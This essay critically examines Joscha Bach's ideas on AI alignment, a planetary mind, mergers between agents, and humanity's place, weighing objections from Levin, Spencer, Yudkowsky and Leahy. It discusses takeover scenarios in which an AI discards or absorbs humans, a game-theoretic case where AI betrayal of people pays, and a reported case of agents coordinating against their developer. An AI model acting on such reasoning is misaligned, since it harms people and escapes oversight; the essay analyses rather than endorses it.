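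Mitochondria and their host cells, however, came to depend on each other without needing to discover a shared purpose. Mitochondria came to reproduce only inside their hosts, so anything that killed the host killed them too. The host came to rely on their energy, while most of their genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes and cannot live alone. Most animals also inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so the mitochondria within a body are nearly identical and have less to compete over.

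The partners still come into conflict when they reach the next generation by different routes. In many plants, mitochondria are passed on through seeds but not pollen, and some carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. Genes in the nucleus have evolved to restore pollen production.

Humans and AI meet these conditions poorly. AI systems depend on people to make their chips and run their power stations, and people increasingly depend on AI. But AI would stop depending on people once machines could do this work more cheaply, which is also when trade stops protecting people. Humans and AI also don't reproduce together. A company can copy an AI to another data centre, and the copy will run whether or not any particular human survives. Engineers might build systems that cannot work without human participation, but a more capable AI could remove that dependence unless its goals already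 included keeping it.

Copies of a single AI model are much better placed to merge with each other, because they are as alike as the cells of a clone and can exchange information quickly. But AIs can cohere with each other without being aligned with people. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, described agents that had coordinated among themselves against their developer's intentions.

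### Which purpose to share

Rutt pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also had shared purposes. Faith, love and hope would help a conquering army as much as a hospital. Bach answered that the underlying purpose of life on Earth is to deal with entropy, the tendency of order to break down, by maintaining complexity and agency. This would let him rank larger agents by how much order they can sustain, and for how long.

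Many people would not accept that ranking. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin argues that human values vary too much for anyone to align an AI to all of them. Some cultures reject even free thinking, individual agency and physical safety, so whoever aligns an AI has to choose a set of values and state it openly. Bach partly agrees. He complained to Rutt that chatbots have no menu from which a Christian could select faith, hope and love, or a liberal could select liberty, equality and fraternity. He hopes to avoid the choice by looking for a larger agent that all these people could serve, but they would probably disagree about that agent for the same reasons they disagree about values.

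Levin also believes that even simple systems can have motives that their makers did not give them, and that a language model's words may have little to do with whatever mind it has. He admits that these views are highly controversial. Even if he is wrong, it is hard to tell from a system's answers whether it shares people's purpose, because a system trained to give answers that people like is likely to say that it does either way.

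Some sympathetic readers of Bach hope to learn the right policies from brains, because neurons have had far longer than human societies to evolve ways to cooperate. But neurons in one brain have nearly identical genes and die together, which may make cooperation much easier for them than for people.

Bach suggested to Aguirre that there must be an optimal number of trees for the planet. Aguirre said that different systems would prefer different numbers, and that nobody knows how to combine many agents' preferences into one answer. Bach replied that preferences are only a means, and that what ultimately matters is how much life the planet can support. When Aguirre objected that people don't have to listen to evolution, Bach agreed, but thought that ignoring it would probably limit how long they last. Bach's standard gives an answer when preferences conflict, but it doesn't favour humans, so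 an AI could meet it by sustaining a great deal of complex life and very few people.

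## The larger mind and the place of humans in it

The largest agent Bach imagines is the planetary mind he described on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023. In his account, an AI that understood how it worked could spread from digital chips to anything able to compute, and would probably absorb the minds it found there.

Bach explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast why he expects one mind instead of many. Animals stay separate because they have separate bodies, but software that can run anywhere has no such boundary. He thinks two mature agents that met would negotiate a merger, provided the result was at least as good as the better of the two.

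This condition does not protect the weaker agent. If one agent scores 7 on whatever measure they use and the other scores 4, the merged agent has to score at least 7, and deleting the weaker one would achieve that. Fridman compared the rule to Genghis Khan's "join us or die". Bach replied that Genghis Khan's version was slightly worse, since it was mostly "die", and that this was what to worry about.

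The merger also explains Bach's doubts about effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want AI built quickly and expect rival systems to keep each other in check. He called this a beautiful position but suspected it was wrong, because rivals that merge when they meet would not stay balanced for long.

Bach thinks people could also join the larger mind, without needing to have their brains scanned. He imagines a machine so empathetic that a person comes to share a mental state with it, finds more room there than in the brain, and gradually moves into it. The person would bring their aesthetics, meaning a particular way of looking at the world, but could leave their knowledge behind because the larger mind would already have it. Fridman asked whether Bach would press a button that uploaded him in this way and ended his present sense of identity. Bach said he would, apart from his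 responsibilities to family and friends, which he called negotiable to some degree.

It is unclear whether people would still see themselves as distinct. Bach told Rutt that he wants the planetary mind to let humans play their part in it, which suggests they would remain recognisable. But he told The Inside View that it wouldn't matter who someone had been before moving over, because "we all are going to be the same entity". Later in that interview he described a gentler arrangement from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which the AI spreads through the network, mostly unnoticed, and uses human-like avatars to talk to people.

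Besides the planetary mind that wakes up angry and erases existing life, Bach described to The Inside View a bad outcome that doesn't require an angry AI. Several AIs might be drawn into a war with each other and with human players before any of them could work out whether to cooperate with people. Short of resources, they would leave the planet "basically formatted", and interesting life would have to build up again. Bach considers a deliberate attack on humanity possible but not very likely. He still hopes that people will be integrated, "if we're lucky".

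The evidence for this sequence is thin, particularly for the move into living tissue. Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected about 800,000 neurons in a dish to a simple version of the video game Pong and reported that the cells improved within minutes. They trained tissue to do a task, but nobody has moved a running mind into or out of tissue.

### What makes a game long

Bach used the prisoner's dilemma to explain the longest game to The Inside View. In the dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. Betrayal benefits a player if they meet only once. Players who expect to meet again also have to consider what they will lose when the other stops cooperating.

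Suppose each player gets 3 points a round while both cooperate, a traitor gets 5 once, and both get 1 a round after that. If *d* is the chance that another round follows, loyalty pays when

3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

which works out to *d* ≥ 0.5. Bach's advice is to behave as if everyone will have to face each other for eternity, so that *d* is as high as it can be.

The result changes if one player can do without the other. Suppose an AI would get 4 points a round once people were gone, because it could use their land. Loyalty still earns it 3 points a round, while betrayal earns it 5 in the first round and 4 in every later one. The longer the game lasts, the more the AI gains by betrayal. Unlike the tumour in Bach's example of a short game, an AI that ran its own power stations could long outlive humanity.

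So a long horizon can't protect people unless the AI values something that includes them. Bach himself told Fridman that he doesn't think life on Earth is about humans, who are a small part of the complexity and agency he wants to last. He compares humanity to a joyful, desperate child with no sense of duty to its own survival. He isn't very hopeful that humanity will exist in a million years, and suspects that if it does, AI will be the reason. From this perspective, he said, preventing AI "looks like a very big sin". He told The Inside View that another slump in AI research might deprive humanity of its last chance to build such minds, since technological civilisation might not last many more decades.

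Bach's standard is that the game should be both long and interesting, and these two goals can conflict. Bacteria have lasted more than three billion years, longer than any animal. When Fridman suggested that the game should stay at least as interesting as it is now, Bach agreed. That rules out a planet of only bacteria, but someone still has to decide how interesting a human society is compared with whatever might replace it.

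### The microbes that lost

Bach defends his view of AI by comparing AI with photosynthesis. He asked Fridman to imagine fungi discovering that photosynthesis was about to displace them and getting together to slow and regulate it. Their response looks wrong to him because photosynthesis made animals possible.

In fact, cyanobacteria were releasing large amounts of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, long before plants existed and probably before fungi did. The oxygen poisoned other microbes. In the version Bach gave The Inside View, the worried organism is an early bacterium, and he pointed out that the old forms of life survive around undersea vents. Their descendants also live in deep mud and in animals' guts. Humans would find it harder to retreat, since they need air, fresh water and a great deal of farmland.

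The comparison also relies on hindsight. Animals have reason to welcome the oxygen from photosynthesis because they descend from the survivors, and the microbes that died had no plans or children they cared about. Bach's interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, objected that a bacterium would not press a button with a 10 per cent chance of transformation and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bach answered with a story about the forests in *The Lord of the Rings*. The disagreement is about the odds, which can't be estimated from the example of photosynthesis.

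Trazzi had just asked whether Bach would let his wife and children die if a thousand AIs with richer experiences came into existence. Bach responded with the photosynthesis comparison and never said yes or no. His theory seems to favour the thousand AIs, but his reluctance to say so suggests that he, too, values some people regardless of their contribution to complexity.

### Would a lasting whole keep its parts?

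Ron Sender and Ron Milo (2021) estimate that a human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day. Most are blood cells, and many of the rest come from the lining of the gut, where a cell lasts a few days. The person survives because of this turnover. If humans were to a planetary mind what cells are to a body, the mind could flourish for a billion years while discarding every human in it.

Unlike many other cells, most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime. A replacement would lack the old cell's connections, which it needed to do its work, so the body has a reason to keep the original. Bach's account of uploading makes it unlikely that the larger mind would have a similar reason to keep people. It would already have their knowledge, and he thinks it could measure their aesthetics by observing them, after which it would no longer need them.

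Bach accepts much of this. He calls humanity a temporary species, which others will replace as children replace their parents. Asked for the probability of doom, he told The Inside View that it was one on a long enough timescale, because even in the best case people will evolve into something they would no longer recognise or care about. He doesn't regard this as bad. But gradual change over many generations is very different from a machine replacing people who are alive now, and Bach doesn't distinguish between them in his account of the longest game.

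Bach offers two reasons why a larger mind might treat its members well. The first is that complex systems tend to reduce friction, and he counts suffering and violence as friction. This is only partly reassuring, since a system can also reduce friction by getting rid of whatever resists it. The second is that an AI that valued consciousness might recognise humans as fellow moral agents. That would protect even people who were of no use to it, but valuing consciousness is a separate value that designers would have to add to the longest game.

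Someone also has to judge which part of the whole is the cancer. In a body, immune cells and other defences do this, and they sometimes get it wrong. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys healthy cells that make insulin. Bach himself has given reasons a planetary mind might judge humanity harmful. He told The Inside View that from the perspective of Gaia, his name for life on Earth as a single agent, humans look "at best something like a tapeworm". He also compared them to locusts in a swarm, each forced to eat as fast as it can because the others will.

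Bach doesn't conclude that anyone should remove the tapeworm, but political movements have drawn that conclusion about groups of people. Nazi propaganda, for example, called Jews parasites on the body of the nation. Bach's best safeguard is a test he gave in his 2026 conversation with Rutt. He said that it is very easy to imagine you are serving a higher purpose, and that the concrete test is whether you harm people or help them. He was thinking of human leaders, but if applied to a planetary mind, the test would rule out much that the longest game seems to allow.

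### Spencer's objection

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer met a similar problem in his essay "The Social Organism" (1860). He thought that societies resemble bodies in that both grow from small beginnings, develop specialised parts that come to depend on each other, and outlive the units that make them up. But he believed that feeling in an animal belongs to a special tissue and serves the whole, while in a society every member can feel and the society has no "corporate consciousness" of its own. Spencer concluded that a state exists for the benefit of its citizens and may not sacrifice them for its own supposed good.

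The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley replied in 1871 that the comparison supports the opposite of Spencer's politics. He argued that a brain controls the body's muscles, so anyone who took the comparison seriously would want a powerful government. The comparison therefore settles little by itself, and Spencer's conclusion depends on his claim about feeling.

Bach's views on companies and states fit Spencer's argument well. He doesn't think a company such as Intel is conscious. He also told Fridman that people who give part of their lives to a company need rules to protect them, and that the Western ideal of letting individuals determine their own lives is too valuable to give up early.

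A conscious planetary mind could be happy or miserable, which would answer Spencer's claim that the whole has no welfare of its own. The other half of his objection would remain, because the mind's human members would still feel. As far as anyone knows, a liver cell suffers nothing when the body discards it, but a person discarded by the larger mind would suffer. The mind's interests would therefore have to be weighed against those of billions of people, and the comparison with a body doesn't show how to do that.

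Bach's theory of suffering adds to the difficulty. He describes pain as a signal that one part of a mind sends to another to improve its performance. If the sender doesn't know what would help, it may keep increasing the pain. He thinks an advanced AI would soon learn to control this process in itself, but people inside a larger mind would receive such signals and might be unable to control them.

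A complete merger would remove the conflict, because no separate people would be left to have interests. Anyone who wants humans to survive would then lose what they hoped to protect. The planetary mind also might not be conscious, since Bach thinks that machines may not need consciousness to be coherent. He told Rutt in 2026 that a self-driving car works without it. If the planetary mind also lacked consciousness, Spencer's objection would apply in full.

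### Yudkowsky and Leahy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that an AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone, and in 2023 he called for an international halt to large training runs. Bach told Fridman that he takes this argument seriously and finds many of the usual replies unconvincing. He also compared Yudkowsky's fear of progress to that of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which has little bearing on whether the argument is right, though he added that Yudkowsky would not send anyone a bomb.

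Bach's main complaint is that Yudkowsky has committed himself to "a very narrow human aesthetic". This misses part of Yudkowsky's position, because he allowed in his essay "Value Is Fragile" (2009) that a good future could be very strange. He feared that an AI which had not inherited human values in detail would fill the universe with something monotonous, which Bach would hate too. When Fridman raised the same possibility, Bach said his answer depended on the perspective he took. He had already said he expected AI to make life on Earth "way more interesting".

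Bach and Yudkowsky therefore differ mainly over what an AI will do if nobody solves the problem of its values. Bach isn't consistently optimistic about this. He told The Inside View that "by default, we first get stupid AI", which he compared to golems that follow the script under their tongue and may be hard to stop. This is close to Yudkowsky's fear, but Bach wants people to respond by building small conscious systems, about as capable as a cat and under safety rules like those in biotechnology, to learn how a machine might come to share purposes with humans. He doubts that delaying a technology ever improves it.

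Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, argued with Bach in June 2023 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (*Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy*, 2023). Leahy says he cares about his friends and family having a good time, not about efficient thermodynamic processes, and that he doesn't want his mother to die. Bach thinks that nobody can write down a set of values for all humanity, because individuals determine their own, and that global control of AI is unrealistic. Leahy thinks that most people could endorse some common values and that humanity has more control over the outcome than Bach believes.

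Leahy also used Bach's idea of coherence against him. He expects humanity to end in ruin by default because it can't coordinate, while several superintelligent AIs could coordinate and might do so against people. Leahy would love to live alongside the kind of AI Bach hopes for, according to MLST, but he doesn't believe it will arrive unless people work deliberately to bring it about.

Trazzi later put Leahy's bluntest line to Bach, that if nobody does that work, "you die, Joscha". Bach answered that he expects to die within about thirty years anyway. He agreed that good AI won't happen by magic, and said that the most neglected safety research is on giving AI purposes it can share with people. His point about dying anyway is weak by his own standards, because earlier in the interview he said that his parents accept death because they have done their part for the next generation. Extinction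 would leave no next generation, so it would remove what makes an ordinary death acceptable to him.

Bach had a better reply to Leahy's moral argument. He said Leahy treats preferences as fixed, although people can change them when they understand their consequences. A barbarian warrior may sincerely want to crush his enemies, but that value no longer works for him or anyone else. Trazzi then asked whether Bach would let someone kill his dog for ten dollars if his whole family forgot that the dog had existed, and Bach said no. That answer fits his concern for conscious beings, but it is hard to derive from the longest game, which one dog's death would barely affect.

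### Sandberg and the cyborg Leviathan

Bach returned to collective agency in a 2026 discussion with Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg* (2026) gives its subject as "the cyborg Leviathan", after the giant artificial person that Thomas Hobbes used in 1651 as an image of the state. The chapter titles include questions about whether moral coordination has a global optimum, whether that optimum is God, and whether superintelligences will converge into a single cosmic mind, but they don't attribute answers to either man. According to another title, pluralism leaves moral collisions unresolved.

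Bach had already told Rutt that he would call such an optimum God. In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg starts from the more modest idea that laws, markets and even queues are tools that cultures have evolved to help people with limited minds coordinate. He argues that if such tools already extend human thinking, software and especially AI can extend it further.

Both men can therefore treat an institution that includes AI as a continuation of something old. But Sandberg describes institutions as solutions to people's problems, powered by people acting autonomously, whereas Bach describes them as agents that people discover and serve. A Leviathan that no longer helped its members would have failed under Sandberg's description, but under Bach's it might still be pursuing very long-term goals.
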